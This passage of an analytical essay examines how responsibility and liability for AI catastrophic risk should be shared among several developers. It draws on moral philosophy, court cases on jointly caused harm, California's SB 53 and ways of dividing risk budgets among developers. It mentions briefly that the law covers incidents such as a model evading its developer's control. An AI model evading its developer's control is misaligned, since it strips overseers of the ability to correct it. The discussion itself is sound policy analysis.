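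The reasoning also has to hold when a company uses it repeatedly. A company that weakens one safeguard to keep up can give the same reason next year for weakening another. Each time, it compares itself with its rivals as they are now, and some of them may have relaxed their own safeguards to keep up with it. To prevent this, the company would have to say in advance how weak its safeguards could become before its participation was no longer justified.

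### What a developer still owes

Despite these disagreements, most of the views support some of the same duties, most clearly the duty to keep safeguards that have a real effect. On every view, these include measures against accidents, as well as misuse safeguards that stop people who wouldn't have switched to another model or that give defenders time to prepare. A developer has a duty to keep these safeguards whether Parfit or Kagan is right, because its own act changes the outcome.

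Several independent reasons support disclosure. Kagan's calculation depends on what rivals do, so a developer that publishes its safeguards helps others make better decisions. Parfit's rule depends on why a company acted, and a public explanation given at the time is better evidence of this than one given after a disaster. Glover raised the possibility that it might be best to keep the "no difference" argument secret even where it is valid, because people would abuse it if they all believed it. For companies, secrecy would probably make the abuse worse, since nobody could challenge a bad argument. The duty to disclose has limits, because details of a dangerous ability could help attackers, and news that a rival is close behind could speed up a race.

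The case for supporting joint limits is strongest when a company can achieve little alone. Parfit wrote that even someone who has chosen the best act available to them individually should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and should persuade the group to act if they can. He thought that promises to cooperate if everyone else does would rarely work in large groups, because unanimity is so hard to obtain, but five companies are few enough to try. Sinnott-Armstrong's view implies the same duty, because he puts the responsibility on governments and asks individuals to press them to act. A company that says only collective action would help undermines that excuse if it then lobbies against such action.

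The duty of repair comes after the harm. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. People would try to console him, but they would think less of him if he felt no worse than a bystander. A company whose model helped an attacker is in a similar position, even if it took every reasonable precaution and the attacker could have used another model. It has records no one else has, so it can warn victims, help investigators and fix the weakness the attacker used. Even a strict consequentialist, who cares only about future effects, would want it to do this.

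The views differ on who should pay. A consequentialist would charge whichever companies can pay most easily or would be most careful in future as a result. Someone who thinks causal contribution matters would charge the company whose model the attacker used. Parfit's original principle suggests that all the unguarded companies should pay, including those whose models played no part. If five companies split $1 billion of damage equally, each owes $200 million, even though each could say that its own model made no difference.

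These philosophers also disagree about whether a developer may drop a safeguard that is expensive and almost certain to have no effect. Glover and Kagan would allow it, as long as the developer has counted the side effects honestly. Parfit probably would have agreed in 1988, but on his 1984 view the company might still be acting wrongly, because its act is one of a set that together cause harm. Bernard Williams would allow the company's engineers to refuse to build the version without the safeguard, even if their refusal saved no one.

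## How courts and statutes treat a small or replaceable share

Governments, coal companies, drug manufacturers and employers have all argued in court that their share of a jointly caused harm was tiny or made no difference. Courts have often rejected the argument that a small share does not count, but they have been less consistent about harm that someone else would have caused anyway. The best-known climate rulings concern what governments must do, so they are a poor guide to when a company must pay damages.

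### "My share is tiny"

In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, states, cities and environmental organisations challenged the US Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Anyone who sues in a US federal court must show *standing*, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant helped to cause and that a favourable ruling would probably reduce. The agency argued that new cars contributed too little to Massachusetts' loss of coastline, and that growing emissions in China and India would probably cancel out any American cut.

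The U.S. Supreme Court (2007) rejected both arguments. It reasoned that governments usually tackle large problems step by step, so most challenges to regulation would fail if nobody could sue over a small step. A cut in US emissions would also slow the growth of global emissions whatever other countries did. The share wasn't especially small, since US transport produced more than 6% of the world's carbon dioxide.

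According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court's First Climate Change Decision* (2016), the vote in *Massachusetts v. EPA* was 5–4, and standing took up most of the majority opinion. The majority gave Massachusetts "special solicitude" because it was a state and because Congress had created a right to challenge the agency. Someone injured by a person using an AI model would have neither advantage. The Court decided only that Massachusetts could sue and that the EPA had to reconsider, not that anyone owed damages.

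A Dutch case involved a much smaller share. The environmental group Urgenda wanted the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25% between 1990 and 2020, while the government relied on a 20% target for the European Union as a whole. The government argued that the extra cut would have no measurable effect on global temperatures. If the country produced 1% of the world's emissions, which is more than it does, the extra five percentage points would be 0.05% of the world total.

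In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order for the full 25% emissions cut. It held that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges each country to do "its part" against dangerous climate change. If courts accepted a small share as an excuse, any country could escape responsibility by pointing to its own size or to the failures of others. The Court added that "no reduction is negligible", because every cut leaves more room in the carbon budget, the amount the world can still emit without exceeding a temperature limit.

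The carbon-budget argument applies to accidents at AI companies, where each company's precautions lower the total risk, but not to misuse when attackers can switch freely among five unguarded models. The argument about escaping responsibility is more useful for misuse. It supports a rule against the excuse that one company's safeguards would make no difference, even when that is true, because the whole risk can remain if all five companies rely on it.

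The Dutch judges held that deciding how much each country must do is mainly a political question, and that courts can enforce only a clear minimum. They could identify a minimum in this case because climate science and international negotiations had produced a widely supported range of emissions cuts for wealthy countries, 25% to 40%. A court that followed *Urgenda* might find that a government must do something about AI risk, but it would have trouble saying how much is enough, because AI safety has no comparable figure.

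The International Court of Justice considered the same problem in its climate opinion of July 2025. It said that a state can be found in breach of its obligations without proof of damage, but that reparation requires a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury. The Court accepted neither some countries' argument that nobody could prove such a link for climate change nor others' argument that judges should presume it. It held that a state isn't excused merely because the damage also had other causes, and that an injured state can pursue one responsible state without pursuing them all.

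Norton Rose Fulbright's *The International Court of Justice confirms the obligations and consequences* notes that the Court's climate opinion was unanimous but isn't binding. It would also be harder to apply to AI. The Court observed that scientists can calculate each country's total contribution to emissions, but nobody has a comparable measure of each developer's contribution to AI risk. The Court also located the wrong in the breach of duties under climate treaties and customary law, including the duty to regulate private companies with due diligence, rather than in the emissions themselves. Governments would need similar duties concerning AI before another state could accuse them of a breach.

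Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the energy company RWE in Germany for about 0.5% of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, in line with RWE's estimated share of industrial greenhouse gas emissions. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed his claim in May 2025 because an expert put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at only about 1%, not because RWE's share was small. The judges accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable for its proportionate share of such costs.

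### "Someone else would supply it"

Coal companies often argue that if a government refuses them a mine, customers will buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. In *Gloucester Resources*, a company that wanted to open the Rocky Hill mine in New South Wales, Australia, argued that refusal could even raise emissions, because production might move to countries with lower environmental standards.

In 2019, Chief Justice Brian Preston of the NSW Land and Environment Court found no evidence that a mine abroad would replace the proposed Rocky Hill coal mine if it were refused. The experts agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand for steelmaking coal, so production was unlikely to move abroad. It was also uncertain that India or Indonesia would approve a new mine in Rocky Hill's place. Whether other coal would replace the project's depended on demand, supply and price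 differences, which the company had to prove.

Preston drew on an American case, *WildEarth Guardians v. US Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The bureau had approved coal leases, assuming that refusing them would change nothing because other mines would replace all the coal. An appeals court called this arbitrary. The bureau had cited no evidence that other mines could easily replace the coal at a comparable price, and its assumption contradicted basic economics, since a larger supply tends to lower the price and encourage people to burn more.

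Preston also thought the company's argument was logically flawed, since a mine's unacceptable environmental impact doesn't become acceptable because some hypothetical mine might have the same impact. In effect, he judged the project by its absolute risk, without subtracting the harm other mines might cause in its place. This reasoning wouldn't persuade someone who asks only whether refusing the mine changes anything. His finding that other Australian mines could meet the demand even partly supports the company's claim, because steelmakers might then burn just as much coal without Rocky Hill. He didn't have to resolve this tension, since he would have refused the mine for its planning, visual and social impacts alone.

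The English case shows that a court can overturn a government decision that handles substitution carelessly. West Cumbria Mining had permission for a new coal mine near Whitehaven and claimed that every tonne would replace one mined elsewhere. Mr Justice Holgate ruled the permission unlawful on 13 September 2024 in the High Court case *Friends of the Earth v Secretary of State for Levelling Up*. He found the minister's approach to substitution inconsistent and irrational, according to Landmark Chambers' *High Court quashes Whitehaven coal mine permission*. The minister had also failed to assess emissions from burning the coal. By the time of the ruling, the government had stopped defending the decision and only the mining company still did.

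*High Court rules planning permission for Cumbrian coal mine was unlawful* (2024) quotes Holgate as finding it "impossible to reconcile the inconsistencies" in the case for the mine. In this kind of review, an English judge checks whether the minister reached a lawful and coherent conclusion, rather than deciding for himself how much coal the mine would displace. The minister's decision failed this test even though it is easier to pass than Preston's.

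Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* notes that some other courts had accepted versions of the substitution argument, which critics call the "drug dealer's defence". *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions*, by the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, describes Preston's ruling as inconsistent with cases in Queensland. The argument also helped Shell in the Netherlands, where a court ordered the company in 2021 to cut its emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% by 2030. An appeals court overturned the order in November 2024, although it agreed that Shell had a duty to limit emissions. One reason was that Shell could comply by no longer reselling other companies' fuel, and competitors would take over that trade.

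An AI developer using the same defence for a misuse risk would need evidence on the conditions that Williams and colleagues question, such as easy switching. That evidence can be stronger than it was for coal, because a new mine in Indonesia was hypothetical, while a rival's open-weight model may already be online for anyone to test. The economic objection is weaker too, because one more unguarded model hardly lowers the cost of misuse if a free one already exists. A court could still follow Preston and hold that an unacceptable risk remains so whoever else creates it, but it couldn't always dismiss the substitute as uncertain.

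### "The harm would have happened anyway"

When someone sues for damages, judges usually start with the *but-for test*, asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the answer is normally no, so the driver caused the injury. The test fails when several people contribute to a harm that would have happened even if any one of them had done nothing, which philosophers call overdetermination.

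Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who spends his career at five asbestos mines, none of which protects him. Exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a fatal cancer. If one company had taken precautions, four exposures would have remained and he would still have become ill. Each company can therefore say that its failure made no difference. Four of the five would have needed to protect him to prevent the disease.

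If the miner had worked at only two of the five mines, each would have been a but-for cause of his illness and he could have sued either. Under the but-for test, adding three more careless employers absurdly frees all five from liability. Williams and colleagues note that courts in some jurisdictions would instead hold every company liable. The Shapley value gives each mine a 20% share, because the second exposure completes the cause of the illness and each mine is equally likely to come second.

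The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives an example in which three people carelessly lean on a parked car at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls off. Any two of them would have been enough, so none is a but-for cause, but the *Restatement* counts all three as causes. An attacker who combined advice from several AI models, any two of which would have been enough, would create the same situation.

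More often, an attacker might use one unguarded model and ignore four others that would have worked equally well. Only the model used contributed to the attack. Courts don't usually excuse a wrongdoer because someone else was ready to do the same thing, nor do they usually make that other party pay. But an alternative cause can reduce damages. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy falling from a bridge grabbed a badly placed power line and was electrocuted. The New Hampshire court held that if the fall would have killed or crippled him anyway, the company owed much less than it would for the death of a healthy boy. However, the boy was already falling when he was electrocuted, whereas an attacker who might have switched models may not have begun to do so.

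A separate problem arises when only one defendant caused the injury but nobody knows which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man. A pellet hit the man's eye, but he couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could show that he hadn't fired the shot.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court extended this idea to a drug called DES, which had caused cancer in the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. About 200 companies had sold it, and decades later a daughter often couldn't find out which company had made her mother's pills. The court allowed her to sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved it hadn't made the pills.

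Market share was a reasonable way to divide liability for DES because the companies used the same formula, but it would be a bad one for AI misuse. Suppose company A has half of all users and good safeguards, while company E has 5% of users, no safeguards and nearly all the attackers. If the attacks caused $1 billion of damage, A would owe $500 million and E $50 million. Courts would also need to rely on market share less often, because a developer's records may show which model an attacker used. But an open-weight model run on a private computer leaves its developer no records. A victim may therefore find it easiest to prove a case against a company that keeps careful logs.

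In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed the same workers to asbestos, and doctors couldn't tell which exposure had caused their mesothelioma. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that materially increasing the risk was enough to make an employer liable. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it decided that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months and made each liable employer responsible for the full amount. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), an employer had to pay in full even though it had raised the victim's risk by only 18% above the level from asbestos in the general atmosphere.

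The British rule is the closest legal equivalent to holding a developer responsible for its absolute risk. But judges have kept the rule narrow because it departs far from normal proof of causation. Extending it from asbestos to software would be a large step.

### Who pays if one of five can't

After a court finds several defendants liable, it has to decide how much the victim can collect from each. Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can collect the whole amount from any of them, and whoever pays can then ask the others for their shares. Under *proportionate liability*, each defendant owes only its own share. If one defendant is bankrupt, the other defendants bear the loss under the first rule, while the victim bears it under the second.

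In the earlier example of unequal safeguards, attackers using the model of company A, B or C would add 3 percentage points of yearly risk, those using D's would add 6, and those using E's would add 9. Suppose an attack causes $1 billion of damage, and a court finds that all five companies were at fault and contributed to it. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| How the court divides the damage | A, B and C owe (each) | D owes | E owes | Victims receive under proportionate liability if E is bankrupt |
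|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| By absolute risk, similar to *Barker* | 125 | 250 | 375 | 625 |
| By Shapley value | 67 | 233 | 567 | 433 |
| By last-in share | 0 | 0 | 333 | 0 |

The last row shows why a court can't divide damages by marginal contribution. Only E has a last-in share above zero, and that share is 3 of the 9 points, so two thirds of the damage would go unpaid even if E could pay everything it owed.

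Under joint and several liability, the victims receive the full $1 billion in every row as long as one liable company can pay. If E is bankrupt and the court divides the damage by Shapley value, A, B and C each pay about $154 million instead of $67 million, and D pays $538 million. Careful companies would then have a financial reason to worry about a careless one, and they might press it to improve or might support minimum standards. They could also reasonably complain about paying for another company's failure to build safeguards.

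Many jurisdictions mix the two rules. In California, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills, but each is liable only for its own share of damages for pain and suffering. If $600 million of the damage were economic and E were bankrupt, the victims would receive the full $600 million and 43% of the remaining $400 million, or about $773 million.

Neither rule has much effect on a developer that has few assets or is out of a court's reach. Selling a capable model doesn't by itself make a company liable. If A's safeguards were reasonable, a court might find that A wasn't negligent, and A would then owe nothing under either rule.

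### What the AI statutes count

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses a material contribution standard instead of the but-for test. The law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the US law firm Goodwin, explains that the harm must come from a single incident and lists the kinds of incident covered, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control.

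A model can contribute to an attack even if another would have served just as well. So on the most natural reading of the Act, five unguarded models each pose a catastrophic risk, even though each one's last-in share is zero. A developer might reply that a contribution that changes nothing isn't "material". The Act doesn't define that word, so a judge would have to choose between the two readings.

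Goodwin notes that the definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information. The exclusion applies only if the information is available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the type of AI model behind all the leading chatbots. A developer therefore can't rely on a rival model's giving the same answers, which could have been a large loophole. For information, California has in effect chosen a pre-AI baseline, but that baseline can change. If someone publishes AI-written instructions on an ordinary website, they might count as publicly accessible from then on. The exclusion is also of little use for cyberattacks that a model carries out itself, because the danger comes from the model's actions rather than from information it provides.

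The definition determines which risks the largest developers must plan for and report on. It doesn't make them pay victims, and it sets no maximum for one company's risk or the total. A company could comply by publishing its approach to catastrophic risk and following it, even if the combined risk from all developers kept growing.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes New York's 2025 RAISE Act proposal as narrower than California's law, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a human attacker inflicted the harm, those activities also had to be a substantial factor in it, and the developer had to have been reasonably able to prevent or mitigate it. That last condition would have let a developer argue that it could not have stopped an attacker who had four other models to choose from. Amendments later brought the Act closer to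 California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's position is less clear. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with its AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Williams and colleagues read Commitment 6 of the Code as allowing a developer to compare its model with open ones when it decides how strictly to protect its own from theft. That makes sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. They are less sure whether a developer may make a similar comparison with competitors' models when it decides on safety measures such as refusals and misuse detection.

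Regulators in other industries do accept safety comparisons, but usually with a good performer. Williams and colleagues cite a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This keeps standards from falling. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. Comparing with the worst performer lets standards fall each time someone does worse.

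### From coal and asbestos to AI

Courts haven't settled whether a developer can reduce its liability by pointing to a rival's model. Some recent AI lawsuits name several companies, but they raise other questions. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot sued both its developer and Google, which she claimed had helped create the same chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. In December 2025, the journalist John Carreyrou and other writers sued six AI companies for allegedly copying their books. If the claims are true, each company committed a separate wrong, regardless of what the others copied.

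The older cases differ from AI misuse because asbestos fibres cause cancer without anyone intending it, while an attacker who uses a model has decided to commit a crime. Courts often hold only the criminal responsible for a deliberate crime, unless the party being sued should have foreseen it and had a duty to guard against it. A victim suing a developer would have to overcome this objection before the number of available models mattered.

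A developer's own safety policy could help a victim show that the harm was foreseeable. A company that declares that its model may help novices build weapons can hardly claim later that it could not have foreseen such misuse. Williams and colleagues think the case for liability may be particularly strong if a company recognises a risk and adds safeguards, then weakens them because a competitor has weaker ones. OpenAI's policy requires it to announce any such change, and the announcement could be used against it in court. This gives a company a reason to keep its safeguards, but also a reason to avoid writing down what it knows about the risk. Disclosure laws such as California's make it harder to stay silent, though a company still has some choice in how it describes a danger that several rivals share.

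## Limiting the total and dividing it among developers

No developer's safety policy and no AI law sets a maximum for the combined risk from all developers. Regulators in other fields have dealt with many sources of risk that are each acceptable alone but could be dangerous together. One solution is a *risk budget*, in which the regulator sets a maximum for the total and gives each source a share. This works well for radiation and aircraft, less well for satellites, and very badly when countries can't agree on the shares, as with carbon dioxide.

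### Radiation and aircraft

Someone who lives near a nuclear power station may also receive radiation from a waste store or a hospital. Regulators therefore limit both the total dose and the dose from each source. The dose limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year from all regulated sources, excluding natural radiation and the person's own medical treatment. A *dose constraint* is a lower ceiling for a single source. In the UK it is 0.3 mSv a year for a new source and 0.5 mSv for a whole site. Three new sources at their ceiling would give a neighbour 0.9 mSv, still within the limit.

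The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose advice most countries follow, once considered raising the constraint for a single source to 1 mSv, the same as the limit for the total. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that the ICRP was moving towards this figure, up from 0.3 mSv in earlier proposals. Three sources could then have each met the constraint and together delivered 3 mSv. In a consultation draft, the ICRP called its figures maximum values for "single dominant sources" and expected countries to choose lower ones, though probably not ten times lower. In its final recommendations in 2007, the ICRP kept 1 mSv as the limit for the total and told regulators to set constraints below it, with a maximum of 0.3 mSv for waste disposal.

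This method works because doses add up. According to UK government advice on its recommendations, the ICRP also assumes that at low doses the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose. Few people live next to three large sources, so a constraint of 0.3 mSv usually keeps the total far below 1 mSv. AI developers are different because everyone is within reach of all their models at once.

Aircraft regulators set a target for the total rate of serious accidents caused by an aircraft's systems and divide it among the possible failures. Each failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness, an aviation safety body, derives this number from accident statistics. Aircraft systems caused about 10% of serious accidents, or four per 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted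 a lower rate and chose a target of one per 10 million. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, and divided the target by 100.

The figure of 100 is an assumption. An aircraft with 300 such failures, each exactly at its limit, would have three fatal accidents per 10 million hours even though every part had passed. The target is also a rate, so it doesn't cap the number of accidents. At one per 10 million hours, 50 million hours of flying a year would lead to five accidents, and 100 million hours would lead to ten.

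Nobody can test a part for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of smaller components, which they can test. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't rely on these calculations alone. Its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), also covers failures that have a common cause, and refers to a separate rule against designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. The FAA found that it couldn't determine the probabilities for some evacuation equipment, because so many events can lead to an evacuation. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. This approach is probably the most useful precedent for AI, where reliable probabilities are also missing.

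### Satellites that each pass the test

Old satellites mostly burn up when they re-enter the atmosphere, but pieces may reach the ground. The usual US limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a casualty for each re-entry, which was reasonable when re-entries were rare. A constellation of 30,000 satellites that each last five years would produce 6,000 re-entries a year. If every one were exactly at the limit, the expected number of casualties would be 0.6 a year.

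The FAA warned Congress about this kind of growth in *Risk Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Proposed Large Constellations* (2023). It happened to reach the same number, which SpaceNews quotes as 0.6 people injured or killed on the ground each year, or about one every two years. The estimate was for 2035 and assumed that the constellations grew as expected and that debris from SpaceX's Starlink satellites survived re-entry. Baker City Herald's *SpaceX slams report implicating it in a potential threat* puts the number of dangerous fragments at around 28,000 a year and notes that the FAA held SpaceX responsible for the largest share of the risk because it operates most of the satellites in orbit.

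SpaceX asked the regulators to correct the report (Wattles, 2023, *SpaceX fires back at FAA report*). The company called the claims "preposterous, unjustified, and inaccurate", according to the Oregon television station KTVZ. Its main argument was that its satellites are built to burn up completely and do so (Geo News, 2023). If that were true, the largest part of the total would disappear, and the FAA accepted that the increase in risk would then be minimal. But SpaceX acknowledged in 2025 that a 2.5 kg piece of a Starlink satellite had landed on a Canadian farm. The fragment shows that SpaceX's figure of zero was wrong, though it doesn't confirm the FAA's estimate.

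The total was also incomplete. The FAA had asked for a study of constellations that the US launches under FAA licences, so the estimate left out China's planned Guowang network of 13,000 satellites, as *SpaceX slams FAA report on falling space debris danger* points out. A national AI regulator would have the same problem with foreign developers.

The Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites in the US, requires applicants to estimate the casualty risk from re-entry, according to the FAA's *Risks Associated with Reentry Disposal of Satellites from Large Constellations*. Regulators can add up these estimates, but they don't have such figures for AI. Forrester (2023), in *FAA concerned over SpaceX space debris*, reports that the FAA might write new rules for large constellations. Until a regulator limits the total, an operator can double the risk it creates by launching twice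 as many satellites, even if every satellite complies with the rules.

### The dispute over carbon shares

The United Nations' climate science panel estimated that the world could emit about 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020 and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Governments broadly accept this kind of estimate but have never agreed on how to divide the carbon budget.

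| Rule for dividing 500 billion tonnes | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to emissions in 2019 | About 70 billion | About 35 billion |
| Equally per person | About 21 billion | About 89 billion |

The first rule rewards countries for having polluted heavily. The second doesn't account for past emissions, so India could reasonably object to it too. If emissions are counted from 1750, the United States has already emitted more than four times its equal per-person share.

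Each country can find a respectable principle that favours it. If the United States chose the first rule and India the second, they would together claim 159 billion tonnes, about 50% more than their combined share under either rule. The Paris Agreement avoids this dispute by letting each country set its own target, so nothing ensures that the targets add up to the budget. AI developers are in a similar position because each writes its own safety policy, but they also have no agreed limit on total risk.

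### One per cent among five developers

Suppose a government decides that the risk of a catastrophic AI accident must not exceed 1% a year. If n developers have independent risks and equal shares, each share is:

share = 1 − (1 − 0.01)^(1/n), or about 1% divided by n

| Developers | Share for each if the total is 1% | Total if each one keeps to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 4.9% |
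| 10 | 0.1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 18.2% |

With five developers, a rule that each must stay below 1% therefore allows almost five times the intended risk. The limit for each satellite re-entry has the same flaw.

The 1% figure is only for easy arithmetic and would be extremely lenient by the standards of other industries. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The paper found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few set them by comparing costs and benefits. Copied limits may not suit AI, because both its benefits and its accidents could be much larger than those of a chemical plant.

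The period a limit covers also matters. A carbon budget covers all future emissions, but a yearly risk budget resets each January. Developers that together kept to a total of 1% a year would have a 39% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in fifty years. If a catastrophe would be permanent, the government should set a limit for the whole period and work backwards to a yearly one. To keep the risk below 1% over a century, the yearly total would have to be about 0.01%, and each of five developers would get 0.002%.

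A government also has to decide which harms the budget covers. Koessler and colleagues say a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer scenarios, because those scenarios make up a smaller part of the overall risk. US rocket launches used to have separate limits for debris, toxic gas and explosions, each 30 in a million. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which kept the total about the same but let a launch company have more risk from debris if it had less from gas. In AI, separate limits for accidents, biological weapons and cyberattacks would make it harder for a developer to offset a serious risk in one area with small risks in the other two. A combined limit would be more flexible but would require a common scale for very different harms.

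A developer shouldn't treat its share of the risk budget as a target. In British nuclear regulation, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator has to reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Under a similar rule, a developer that could cheaply cut its risk from 0.2% to 0.05% would have to, even though 0.2% was already within its share.

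### Where the division fails

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can reliably tell whether a developer's yearly risk is 0.2%. A clean record proves very little, because it would take about 1,500 years without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that one developer's risk was that low, or 300 years with five identical developers. Aviation has the same difficulty with its billion-hour standard, but its engineers know how often valves and circuits fail. No comparable failure rates exist for the parts of an AI model.

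Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions but not yet determine them. They recommend that companies use limits on risk to decide where to draw their capability lines, and then rely mainly on those lines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that estimates for rare catastrophes tend to span a very broad range, and recommends a margin of safety. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, a developer that reports 0.2% might have a true risk of 2%. It would have to report 0.02% to be reasonably sure of staying within its share.

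A strict limit also gives developers a reason to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest breaking each risk into steps and having a different assessor estimate each one. For a biological attack, for example, one assessor might look at acquiring the pathogen and another at releasing it. That would make it harder for anyone to adjust an estimate to bring the total under the limit. It wouldn't help if the developer had left a step or a whole scenario out of the risk model.

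Misuse risk can't be divided among developers the way accident risk can. Suppose misuse may add at most 0.9 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, each of five developers gets a share of 0.18, and attackers all go to the least guarded model. If every developer keeps to its share, the total is 0.18 points, so the division was five times stricter than necessary. If four developers keep to their shares and the fifth allows 6 points, the total is 6, and the other four developers' safeguards have done nothing to lower it. A budget that counted only last-in shares would be even worse, because five developers with no safeguards could each report zero.

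A common minimum standard fits this kind of misuse better than dividing the total among developers, but the standard can still depend on how many developers there are. In the earlier example, unguarded models added 9 points, so keeping the total to 0.9 points means stopping 90% of misusers, which a single developer would have to do alone. If misusers can try five developers' models in turn, and failing with one doesn't make success with the next less likely, each developer would have to stop 97.9%, or about 99% with ten developers. An open-weight model would have to meet the standard before its release.

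Faults that several developers share don't belong in any one developer's part of the budget. The government could set aside 0.4 percentage points of the 1% for them and divide the remaining 0.6 equally among five developers, who would get 0.12% each. Somebody would have to be responsible for keeping the shared risk within 0.4%, for example by inspecting the outside testers and training methods that several companies use. The FAA considers common causes separately, which is a good model.

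If a sixth developer entered, each developer's share would fall from 0.2% to 0.17%, and the existing five would have to become safer to stay within the rules. They might then try to keep newcomers out and present this as safety policy. The government could reserve part of the risk budget for new companies, much as a radiation dose constraint of 0.3 mSv leaves room for other sources. It would still need the power to turn companies away once the reserve was gone, because a limit on each developer doesn't limit the total if the number of developers can keep growing.

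### Equal shares, shares by use and trading

Equal shares are simple, and they suit accidents during development, which can happen before a model has any users. But a company could split in two to claim two shares. A company with less capable models would also receive as much of the budget as one at the frontier, although it might need very little.

If shares depended on use instead, a company with half of all users would get 0.5% and one with a twentieth would get 0.05%. This makes sense for harm to users, which rises with their number, and it resembles aviation's limit per flight hour. It is a poor fit for loss of control, because having a popular chatbot doesn't entitle a developer to run more dangerous experiments. A new company without users would also have no share, so it could never legally start.

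A government could also divide the budget according to benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe a similar approach in shipping. Regulators took the ratio of risk to benefit from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and applied it to ships, using company revenue to estimate the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it leaves out much of the value of scientific discoveries. Using it would also give the largest allowance to the company with the most paying customers.

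Trading lets developers reduce risk where it is cheapest. Suppose developers A and E each have a risk of 0.3% and a share of 0.2%. A can cut its risk by 0.1 points for $50 million, while E would have to spend $400 million for the same cut. If each makes its own cut, they spend $450 million in total. If A instead cuts 0.2 points and sells the spare 0.1 points to E for $200 million, the combined risk is the same but the cuts cost $100 million. Both developers are better off.

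The United States has used this method since 1995 for sulphur dioxide, the gas that causes acid rain. It worked largely because power plants had to install monitors in their chimneys, so everyone knew how much each plant emitted. AI developers would be trading estimates of risk rather than measured amounts. If E's true risk were ten times what it reported, the 0.1 points it avoided cutting would actually be a full percentage point, and the trade would have increased the total risk.

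For misuse, trading risk allowances would be harmful even with perfect measurements. If A and E both keep to 0.2 points and attackers choose the weaker model, the total is 0.2. If E then buys 0.1 points from A and uses them, A is at 0.1 and E is at 0.3, so attackers go to E and the total rises to 0.3. Developers therefore shouldn't be able to buy permission to have the weakest safeguards in the industry.

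No single method fits every harm. The most practical combination is probably an equal limit for each developer on accidents during development, a maximum rate of harm per user, and the same minimum safeguards against misuse on every model. Until the estimates improve, a regulator could apply the accident limit by requiring particular protections, such as isolated test environments and outside checks, as the FAA does with evacuation equipment. The regulator would not have to claim to know exactly how much risk remains.

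### Who could measure the total

Companies and governments each hold only part of the information needed to estimate the total risk. Koessler and colleagues note that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about possible attackers and society's weak points. A company's Risk Report can therefore describe the company's own models in detail, but not what rivals' models do or how many people are looking for help with an attack.

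Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also warn that if companies can include rivals' future models in their risk estimates, each can use the recklessness it expects from others to excuse its own. A public body that made one estimate for all companies would weaken that excuse.

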